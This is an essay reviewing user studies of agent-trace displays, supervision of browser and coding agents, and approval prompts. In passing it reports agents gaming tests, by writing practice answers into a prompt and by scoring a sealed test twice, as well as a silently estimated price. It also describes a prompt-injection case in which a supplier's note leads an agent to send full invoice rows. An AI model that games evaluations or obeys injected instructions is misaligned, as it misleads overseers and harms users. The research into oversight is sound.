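Eight participants each examined two recorded runs, one in each display, and half started with AgentGUI. In one run an agent trained an image classifier, and in the other an agent improved a prompt for answering medical exam questions. For each run, participants took a quiz of 14 or 15 questions about what the agent did overall, how long things took, which files it produced, which commands it ran and how to debug the run. They had five minutes to explore each display, and the quiz included directions to the relevant information.

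Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and answered 93 per cent correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80 per cent with the dashboard. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI. It saved the most time on questions about output files (74 seconds) and about how long things took (59 seconds). The second saving makes sense because AgentGUI charts the time spent, while dashboard users have to work it out from the times on the messages.

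The speed result is fairly solid for such a small group. If the display made no difference, each person would be equally likely to be faster with either one. Eight people give 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of who was faster with which display, and Zhao and colleagues counted how many would produce an average difference at least as large as the real one. For overall speed, about six of the 256 did (p = 0.023). For questions about time, two did, the lowest possible number, which means all eight people were faster with AgentGUI.

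The accuracy result is weaker because one score of 50 per cent pulled the dashboard's average down to 80 per cent. Without that score, the average would be about 87 per cent if it belongs to one of the five question types, or about 84 per cent if it belongs to one of the eight participants. Either way, most people did better with the dashboard than the overall average suggests.

These results all concern lookup. Participants answered set questions about a trace, so they knew what to find and where to look. They skipped the hardest parts of checking an agent's work, which are suspecting a problem, choosing where to look, knowing what a correct result would be and deciding when they have looked enough.

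In one run in this experiment, the agent wrote the answers to its practice questions into the prompt, against its instructions. It then scored 100 per cent on the practice questions and 42 per cent on the test. In another run, the agent scored itself twice on a test that was supposed to stay sealed. A researcher who relied on either run without noticing the fault would have a serious problem. Zhao and colleagues knew about these faults, so they could have tested whether people notice them unprompted by showing the same runs without hints and asking people whether they would use the results.

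Faster lookup may still help people detect errors. As a rough model,

chance of catching an error = share of the trace checked × chance of recognising the error when checking it.

Suppose a person has time to check a tenth of a trace with the dashboard, errors are equally likely anywhere in the trace, and the quiz scores approximate the chance of recognising an error. The person would catch 8 per cent of errors with the dashboard. With AgentGUI, they would catch 9.3 per cent if they checked the same tenth and stopped there, or about 15 per cent if they used the saved time to check about 16 per cent of the trace. The same gain in speed could therefore nearly double error detection or barely change it, depending on how people use the saved time. This model overestimates detection with both displays, because recognising an error is usually harder than answering a question about it.

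The other experiments also gave participants some of the answer in advance, though in different amounts.

| Tool | What participants knew at the start | What they had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| AGDebugger (diagnosis) | The run had failed, and what the right answer was | Where and why it went wrong |
| AgentStepper (bug tasks) | A bug in the agent's program had made the run fail | What the bug was |
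| XAgen | They had to improve the workflow | What was wrong and how to fix it |
| AgentGUI | The questions, and where to look | The answers |
| MUSE experiment | The task and the data | Whether the agent's work was sound, with warnings in two of the three displays |

This setup is realistic for a developer investigating a known failure, but less so for one deciding whether to release an agent that seems to work. AgentStepper's result is encouraging for investigating known failures. The MUSE experiment comes closest to a release decision, but it didn't record whether people accepted good results and rejected bad ones. Participants in the five experiments never had to sort sound runs from faulty ones, so there is no error detection rate or false-alarm rate for any of the tools.

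### Seeing against intervening

A visual debugger shows people more of a run and often lets them change it, and either feature could explain a benefit. A developer may find a bug because a diagram makes it visible, or because they changed one message and the problem disappeared. The difference matters to tool designers because drawing a picture of a finished run is much easier than saving an agent's state so that people can return to it.

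The experiments suggest that seeing what an agent did can help people even when they don't intervene. AgentGUI's users only looked and still answered questions faster, and AgentStepper's users found more bugs in recorded runs. There is less evidence that intervening improves diagnosis. In the AGDebugger experiment, people described errors equally well with and without resets, but the version with resets also added the overview, so the comparison couldn't have separated the effects of resets and the overview.

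MUSE and the layered summaries make a better comparison, because both showed people summaries and the same kind of warnings, but MUSE also let them ask questions, check the work and fix problems in place. People using MUSE were more confident and fixed more warnings, but they did not complete more tasks successfully. If this holds up in larger groups, it would be a reason for caution, since people may feel surer of a result partly because they helped produce it. However, the two displays also organised their summaries differently. MUSE grouped them by stage of the data work, while the other display grouped them by the agent's activities, and participants found MUSE's version easier to understand.

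Zhao and colleagues also report a benefit from intervening, but in their experiment a model intervened instead of a person. It audited the work of smaller agents and sent them feedback on what was missing, which raised the share of completed tasks by up to 34 percentage points. The scoring program checked only that the required files were present. The experiment also had no comparison group that was simply instructed to try again, so some of the gain may have come from the second attempt rather than the audit. Zhao and colleagues leave live steering by people to future work.

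Intervening should have one advantage, because a rerun produces evidence that isn't in any record of the original run. For example, a developer can correct the extracted invoice text and see whether the ledger entry then comes out right. This mostly helps with finding the cause of an error. A person has to suspect a figure before they think of changing it, so being able to edit may do little to help people notice silent defects.

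An experiment could separate the two effects by giving each of four groups a different tool: a read-only plain log, a plain log with editing and reruns, a read-only visual display, or a visual display with editing and reruns. All participants would judge the same mixture of sound and faulty runs, without knowing which were faulty, and state how sure they were of each verdict. Comparing the two read-only tools would show the effect of the visual display, and comparing the two logs would show the effect of editing and reruns. If the visual display with editing and reruns improved judgments by more than the sum of those two effects, each feature would be making the other more useful.

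A fifth group could watch only reruns that someone else had chosen. If they judged as well as the people who did the editing, the benefit would come from the extra evidence rather than from being in control. If they were also less confident, the sense of control would be raising confidence without improving judgement.

Such an experiment would need many more people than the existing ones had. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 70 per cent in the share of errors that people catch, the researchers would need about 93 people in each group if each person judged one faulty run. They would need fewer if each person judged several faulty runs, but people who saw many in a row would soon start to expect them.

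## Experiments on judging a finished run from its trace

Unlike most participants in the debugging experiments, an end user who returns to a finished task doesn't know whether anything has gone wrong and has to decide whether to accept the agent's answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, examines this decision in three studies of Magentic-UI, a research system that operates a web browser for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents.

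### Errors that people missed while the agent worked

Magentic-UI first shows a plan that the user can edit. As the agent works, one panel lists the planned steps, the actions within each step and a short summary of each group of actions. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot in the panel that shows the live browser. The user can take over the browser at any time, and the agent has to ask for approval before doing anything irreversible. At the end, the agent gives an answer and summarizes how it got there.

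In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could change the plan, step in and try again. Even so, the final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

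In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. An estimated price in a sum looks much like one from the aquarium's website, so this is a typical silent defect. A visible failure might have made people look harder, as several users of coding agents reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026).

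One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the food order. The written trace listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser held only two. Both the trace and the basket were available in the same control room, but people may not compare them.

Some people noticed a problem but carried on. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough.

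The correct answer was also sometimes debatable. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted to use the average, the highest price or the weekend price. The researchers scored generously, accepting the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else.

The study had no second display for comparison, so it can't show whether the trace helped. The error rates also combine the agent's failures with people's failures to catch them. But inexperience is probably not the main explanation for the errors. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same sessions and reports that 83 per cent of participants had used a research agent in the previous 30 days and half had used an agent that operates a computer.

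Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and later measurements in *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) suggest the complaint was reasonable. Across 96 runs by web agents, the average run had about 12 steps, and a person needed only about three of them to check the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

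If the full trace is too long, the obvious remedy is to condense it. In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of doing so:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display gave a short written account of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- The specification display listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

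Participants imagined that they had set a task earlier and were returning to the finished result. They judged whether the answer was correct, and could say they had too little information to tell. The full trace was available beside each summary. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly (of 23) | Right answers judged correctly (of 12) | Average time on a wrong answer |
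|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 (39%) | 11 (92%) | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 12 (52%) | 10 (83%) | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 15 (65%) | 12 (100%) | 9 min 2 s |

When participants explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason, given by six of the 12, was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done something similar.

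One of the flowchart tasks shows why this is weak evidence. The agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that were highly rated on TripAdvisor and recommended by at least three people with children. Searching for hikes and then reading their reviews is a sensible plan, but the agent missed three of the four correct trails and included an incorrect one. A good plan can produce a bad answer if the agent carries out one step badly, and most agents now make decent plans.

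Some invented figures make the point clearer. Suppose an agent is right half the time, and its process looks reasonable in 95 per cent of its good runs and 85 per cent of its faulty ones. After seeing a reasonable process, a person should put the chance of a right answer at

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 0.53.

That is barely higher than the 0.50 they started with. An unreasonable process would change the chance much more, lowering it to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25. So it makes sense to reject an answer because the process looks bad, but a process that looks good is only a weak reason to accept one.

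In at least one case of this kind, the flowchart helped a participant notice that the agent's process had no step for checking whether a reviewer had children. A diagram should make a missing step visible. Another participant said the flowchart was not enough to find errors unless a whole step was based on a wrong assumption.

In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some participants also began examining a model's reasoning by judging whether the plan was reasonable, and many found long reasoning hard to follow. Judging the plan is a natural shortcut when there is too much to read, and a flowchart makes it easier.

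The ranking of the displays is much less certain than the explanations people gave. Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the flowchart may have had harder errors. Fisher's exact test for the difference between 9 and 15 out of 23 gives a p-value of about 0.14, even if we treat every judgement as independent. The researchers also scored the displays differently, counting "insufficient information" as correct for both wrong answers in the citation display but for only one of the two in each of the others.

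Time is another possible explanation. People spent almost two minutes longer on a wrong answer with the specification than with the flowchart, and they consulted the original trace eight times with the specification and four with the flowchart. Several found the specification confusing because it didn't show how the agent had worked. That confusion may have helped by making them go back to the evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing this possibility.

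The researchers also made all the displays by hand and picked the clearest screenshots. Where the trace wrongly showed a requirement as met, they ticked it anyway. A real product would need software to write the summaries, and that software would add its own mistakes.

On average, participants liked the flowchart least of the three displays, and nobody ranked it best for checking answers. Users of the debugging tool XAgen had liked its flowchart best, perhaps because they needed to know how the parts of a workflow fitted together, whereas Magentic-UI's users only needed to know whether an answer was right.

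### A better display and no extra errors caught

For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full trace. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that the trace was inconclusive, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted the requirement. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. The comparison display had only the original Magentic-UI trace and screenshots.

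Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and two answers in each set of four were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and which tasks went with which display, so this comparison is much fairer than the one between the flowchart and the specification. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web freely. They answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 ("not at all confident") to 7 ("extremely confident").

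Overall accuracy was 73 per cent with the original trace and 77 per cent with the new display. Readers can calculate the number of judgements of each kind from the published averages.

| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when catching a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
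| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new display was meant to help people find errors, but they caught the same number of wrong answers with it as with the original trace. The display improved accuracy by reducing false alarms, which is worthwhile, but the whole gain came from two right answers that people rejected with the original trace.

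It may have helped people find errors faster. They took 41 seconds less on average when they caught an error, but only 12 seconds less across all judgements.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original trace, people were more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one. The gap was

5.05 − 3.64 = 1.41 points.

With the new display, it was

4.71 − 4.82 = −0.11 points.

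About four-fifths of the change came from higher confidence in wrong answers, and the rest from lower confidence in right ones.

A gap like this is useful even if people never think about it. A clerk who accepts an invoice but feels unsure might ask a colleague before paying it. If the clerk feels less sure about the bad invoices than the good ones, the bad ones are more likely to get this second check. As a rough guide, if the ratings follow a bell curve, a rightly accepted answer would get a higher confidence rating than a wrongly accepted one about 76 per cent of the time with the original trace. With the new display, the figure would be about 48 per cent, which is no better than chance.

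These numbers are very uncertain because people wrongly accepted only 11 answers with each display. The researchers report Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Effect of the new display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
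| Overall accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence in wrongly accepted answers | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence in rightly accepted answers | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

Only the interval for confidence in wrongly accepted answers excludes zero, and it barely does. The interval for time includes zero, so even the claim that people found errors faster is tentative. The reported averages and spreads imply that the confidence gap shrank by 1.52 points, with a rough interval from 0.1 to 2.9, but that calculation treats each rating as independent even though the same 12 people supplied all of them. The gap probably shrank, but the data aren't enough to establish that it disappeared.

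Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that free access to the web may explain why accuracy hardly changed. Many participants redid the task themselves, whichever display they had, and this may have reduced the differences in accuracy between displays. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life. If so, the display would matter more in ordinary use, though the experiment can't show whether it would help or do harm.

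They suspect that the green check marks caused the rise in confidence. A mark meant only that the trace recorded a requirement as met, so a faulty run could have a mark beside every requirement. One participant said that the system seemed "100% confident" because of the check marks. Showing some people the same display without the marks would be an easy way to test this explanation.

The links may also have contributed, because they made many things easy to check. Participants often checked parts with a clear right answer, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. In the museum and aquarium tasks, for example, a person could confirm that the agent added the prices correctly without checking whether it used the right prices. This would give them reason to feel more confident about the arithmetic, but not about the prices.

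Verdicts were slightly better with the new display. Higher confidence does harm only if it changes what people do, and the experiment ended before anyone had to act on a verdict. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues leave open whether the added confidence would lead to worse decisions.

### Does the pattern hold with other displays?

The closest test to a replication is that of HANSEL, a display that selects the web pages an agent relied on. It opens each page live, restores the agent's filters and searches, and highlights the relevant parts in red. If the agent searched for flats in the wrong town, the user can correct the town on the page and see the new results. The comparison display showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both displays included the agent's step-by-step actions.

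Zhang and colleagues recruited 14 participants through a university, and more than half had never used an AI tool's agent mode. Each person checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and for each one submitted the answer they believed was correct, so they had to correct errors as well as notice them.

| | Comparison display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected (of 28) | 17 | 19 |
| Right answers kept (of 28) | 25 | 27 |
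| Average time for a correct submission | 168 s | 130 s |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

Again, people were faster and much more confident, but the difference in accuracy was small and not statistically significant. A language model chose HANSEL's pages automatically, so this pattern isn't limited to hand-made displays like the one behind the Magentic-UI result. Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence separately for right and wrong submissions, so it is unclear whether the confidence gap shrank here too.

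The recordings suggest that the time went to work outside the display, where people searched the web and sometimes repeated the agent's task from scratch. Among the checks that ended in a correct submission, people using HANSEL finished half without leaving the display, compared with 2 of 42 for people using the comparison display. HANSEL reduces that outside work, but it also keeps people following the agent's steps. Some participants accepted the answer after checking only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, which is the reasonable-process problem again.

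Neither experiment rules out a useful improvement in error detection. If we simply add their results together, people dealt correctly with 30 of 52 wrong answers using the simpler displays and 32 of 52 using the newer ones, a gain of four percentage points. The 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 23. A display that caught a fifth more of the errors would be well worth building, but these experiments were too small to detect such an improvement reliably.

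VibeTrace, a visual display for coding agents, produced a much larger gain on a different kind of task. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, gave 20 people ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs. With VibeTrace, they answered 95 per cent correctly and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76 per cent and 100 seconds with the coding agent's ordinary display. Some questions were about where an error was or what had caused it, so people knew what to look for, as they did in AgentGUI's quiz.

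*ReTrace* (2025) compared two visual displays of a model's reasoning with the raw text and found no gain in people's judgements of whether an answer was correct. But the tasks were easy, and people judged 17 of 18 answers correctly from the raw text, so there was almost no room for improvement.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high school graduates judged a model's answers to science and maths problems from a very hard university entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to check the answer by solving the problem themselves. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation. The percentages of wrong answers rejected are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

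| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 48% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 53% |

The full reasoning and the one-sided argument led people to accept more right answers, but also a few more wrong ones. Only the explanation with arguments on both sides raised the share of wrong answers people rejected by more than about a percentage point. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this kind really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

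That conclusion goes too far. People who saw the full reasoning were right just as often overall, 60.4 per cent of the time. Sensitivity (*d′*) was also about the same, at 0.57 for the full reasoning and 0.54 for the arguments on both sides, compared with 0.19 for the answer alone. The two groups differed mainly in how ready they were to accept an answer. That still matters in practice, because someone who pays invoices should prefer the display that makes people more cautious. But the differences amount to a handful of judgements, and the explanations concerned exam problems rather than an agent's actions.

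The exam experiment and the Magentic-UI result together support the idea that presentation affects people's judgments more when they have no other evidence. The display hardly affected people's verdicts when they could search the web, but the form of an explanation affected how much they accepted when it was all they had.

### Showing assumptions and missing information

The most promising part of the specification display is its list of assumptions. Many requests leave something open, and the agent has to settle it. Magentic-UI's assumptions about where a family lived seem to have depended on the layout of the website. It consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington State when it looked up the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page, and that they didn't when it looked up the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box to get their price.

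A family from Seattle would see the problem at once if the display listed "assumes you are not a Washington resident", but they would be much less likely to notice an unticked box in one of many screenshots. In the sessions with the original Magentic-UI, only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. An automatic judge can't confirm this kind of error from the trace either, because only the user knows where the family lives.

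The other promising feature is showing what the agent failed to find. Five of the ten wrong answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' two experiments with finished runs left out something that belonged. For example, the agent reported that no film met a set of criteria when *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did, and it named one member of Apple's board when three fitted the description. A trace records what the agent opened and read, so it gives people little help in noticing pages the agent never visited. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar problem with flawed chains of reasoning, where omissions were the hardest errors for people to detect.

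One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent could not find, while the flowchart and the citations conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any." Participants also wanted the display to distinguish requirements that the evidence contradicted from those the agent could not confirm. A contradiction is a reason to reject the answer, while missing information is a reason to keep looking. The researchers added the red crosses and yellow question marks to show this difference.

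However, people in the controlled test could see the assumptions and the question marks, and they still caught only 13 of the 24 wrong answers. One participant accepted a result partly because the assumptions, like the plan, made sense. A list of assumptions can therefore give people another reason to accept a result. Two participants also worried that a short list meant the display had left something out.

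A working product would also need software to identify the choices worth showing. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents test cases for this in software engineering, some involving omitted requirements and others involving substitutions that change the meaning. Software that did better on these tests would produce more complete lists, but people would still have to read them critically.

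Another approach is to make people look for the assumptions themselves. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* with 214 people who used an AI system for writing tasks. The system produced a plan and a draft. Before deciding whether to accept the draft, one group answered short questions about the plan's assumptions. A second group considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth went straight to the draft.

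The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental workload. Combining them with the what-if questions had no clear advantage and may have done harm. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company choosing between the two based on user feedback would probably have picked the less effective one. Nobody has shown that the same questions would help people judge an agent's finished run, which involves a long trace as well as a plan. But the experiment was much larger than the tests of displays, and it changed what people did before they gave their verdict instead of only changing what they saw.

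## Experiments on supervising an agent while it works

A person who checks an agent's work only after it finishes may be too late to stop it from paying the wrong amount or sending the wrong file. Someone who watches the agent work can still stop it, but has to notice the problem before the agent moves on. Supervision can reduce harm by preventing problems or by helping people correct them, and researchers who measure only the final harm can't distinguish these two effects.

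### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, OpenAI's browser-operating agent. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation.

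Supervisors saw a split screen, with the agent's plan in text on one side and a recorded video of its actions on the website on the other. They could pause the video, let it continue, or skip the task. Letting it continue counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. They couldn't correct the agent or take over.

Tang and colleagues report that supervision made people less likely to fall for the dark pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks. But according to their published rates, people did better in ten tasks and worse in two, and in the other four everyone avoided the dark pattern either way. The averages below also take account of what Operator did in an earlier test without a supervisor.

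| Dark patterns | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that Operator avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
| The 5 where Operator stopped to ask the user | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 | 72% | 85% |

Supervisors could do well on the 11 that Operator avoided just by letting the video run. The other five depended more on their own judgement, and supervisors still fell for nearly half. One website made an optional account look compulsory. Only 25 per cent of supervisors avoided registering, compared with 40 per cent of people working alone, but each group had only 10 to 12 people, so the difference is about one person.

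Some of the improvement came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Ending the task counted as avoiding the dark pattern, even if the participant had not recognised it. Every website had a dark pattern, so the experiment can't show how often participants would have stopped an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

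### How people can avoid more and notice less

Participants also seemed to notice less when supervising, though the difference could easily be due to chance. When asked after each task whether they had noticed anything manipulative, they answered no 66 per cent of the time when supervising and 59 per cent when working alone, a gap of about 12 answers in 176.

The interviews are stronger evidence. Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, and two had checked only the browser tab it opened. Another said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." This is attentional tunnelling, in which people focus on one source of information and miss relevant things elsewhere. A live view could encourage this because all the movement is where the agent is working, while a better product or a hidden charge may be elsewhere on the page.

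Eight participants described switching between the two panels, and some of them missed actions while doing so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Tang and colleagues conclude that supervision raised cognitive load, but they base this on interviews rather than a workload score. They suggest putting the agent's reasoning and warnings on the web page itself, so people only have to look in one place. They didn't test that design, and all the supervisors used the same split screen, so the tunnelling may come from supervision in general rather than from this display.

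People supervising an agent can avoid more dark patterns while noticing fewer, because the agent may bypass a dark pattern that neither of them has recognised. Suppose each of 100 tasks contains one dark pattern. A person working alone notices and avoids 40, and avoids half of the other 60 by luck, for a total of 70. A good agent bypasses 80, and its supervisor notices and avoids 5 of the remaining 20. Together they avoid 85, although the supervisor notices only 25% of the patterns the agent didn't bypass, compared with 40% for the person working alone.

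The result depends heavily on the agent. If the agent's route bypassed only 50 of every 100 dark patterns, and the supervisor still noticed a quarter of the rest, together they would avoid about 62, fewer than a person working alone would. Tang and colleagues chose Operator because it was the best of the six agents they tested. Three of the others each fell for six of the 16 dark patterns, so supervising one of those might have gone much worse.

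### Meeting fewer problems without getting better at correcting them

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent in a study with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how people divided the work with the agent and how closely they stayed involved.

Strategy affected how often people faced a problematic action more reliably than whether they could correct one. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's ability to stop or correct an action once it was visible did not improve as much.

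That can still be a large benefit, because halving the number of problematic actions also halves the number left uncorrected, even if people correct the same share.

But planning can't prevent every error. The clerk's agent could follow a good plan and still misread 1840 as 1480, and someone has to pay attention during the run to catch that.

Chen and colleagues found from participants' accounts that people needed the right controls and also had to recognise that a risky moment required their judgement. Participants did not rate any of the four strategies best on every measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and these depended on the context.

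### A passed check as a status light

Silent defects are hard to recognise in this way because the agent's work looks finished and no error appears. The main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* tested how people handle them. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's first version of the code was correct in two tasks, silently defective in two and visibly faulty in two. Only the visibly faulty code failed the automatic checks.

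Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. Their work had to pass checks before they could submit it, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round of tasks, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second).

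People could misread a passed check much as the operators at Three Mile Island misread their lamp. One participant said of the checks and some test cases that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". In this experiment, a third of the agent's first versions were correct and two-thirds passed, so a pass raised the chance that the code was correct from one in three to one in two, which is useful to know but doesn't justify near-certainty.

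Most people didn't simply stop at the green light, though. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| What happened | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| There was a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| They examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| They produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| They recognised the defect | 30 |
| They fixed it | 26 |

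Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. People most often went wrong when deciding what to check. Many reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing an ordinary charge would not reveal this defect, but testing a €100 charge followed by a €100 refund would, because the balance should be zero.

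A display that only shows more of the agent's actions may not help much. The researchers suggest that future systems show what a passed check establishes and what remains untested, but they didn't try this. A message such as "passed three basic tests; refunds not tested" would at least give people a place to start checking.

The researchers also didn't compare control rooms or include a group without the checks, so the experiment can't show whether the green light made people less careful. The 39 per cent success rate also depends on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8 per cent in one task to 75 per cent in another.

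More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 when they didn't, though they may have spent part of the extra time making the repair. When they resolved the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured supervision by counting clicks and messages could easily mistake the most careful people for the least active.

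### Does one visible failure make people more careful?

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One explanation is that the failure made people alert and a single success then made them complacent again.

But people who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed it about 39 per cent of the time. If a failure raised people's alertness and the effect then wore off, their success rate should have fallen back to about 39 per cent, not to 9 per cent (1 in 11). The 50 per cent rate straight after a failure is also not far above 39, so most of the contrast comes from the 9 per cent figure, which is based on only six people. The researchers call the evidence suggestive, which seems about right.

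The improvement between the two rounds of three tasks was larger. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round, then saw how their solutions had done, and fixed 18 of 35 in the second round. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they were better at recognising the defects. Their average confidence hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

The feedback may have taught people what kind of mistake to look for, much as planted errors might in a workplace. Practice or suspicion could also explain the improvement. One participant said the first results made them think there might be a trap in the questions. A comparison group that got no feedback would help separate these explanations.

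### Showing what an approval will lead to

Many agents ask for permission before an important action, so a supervisor often has to judge the action from one approval prompt. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, point out that a harmless-looking action may be harmful because of what came before it. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user sees no reason to refuse.

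Their alternative prompt shows the user's original instruction, the exact action and its combined effect, which is that the file contains material from the raw invoice rows and approving would send it to the auditor. Links lead to the recorded events that support this description. The person still has to decide whether the action breaks the user's rule.

Eighty volunteers tested four versions of the prompt, with 20 people per version. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

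| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 | 110 | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 52 | 108 | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 39 | 105 | 39 s |
| The same facts, linked, with the combined effect stated | 29 | 103 | 33 s |

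People using the last prompt approved less than half as many unsafe requests as people who saw only a short description, and took about twice as long. They were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, rather than simply rejecting more of everything. Sensitivity (*d′*) rose from 1.26 with the short description to 1.60 with the log and 1.77 with the combined effect.

But most of the reduction came from giving people more facts. Compared with a log that contained the same facts, stating the consequence lowered unsafe approvals from 39 to 29. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. So stating the consequence probably helped, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

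They also report that people's confidence was better calibrated with the new prompt. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and the score fell from 0.164 with the log to 0.143. However, the Brier score also falls when people are right more often. People who always stated their group's true accuracy as their confidence would score

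0.775 × 0.225 ≈ 0.174 with the log, and

0.808 × 0.192 ≈ 0.155 with the new prompt.

That difference of 0.019 is almost as large as the one Hossain and colleagues found, so better accuracy could account for nearly all of theirs.

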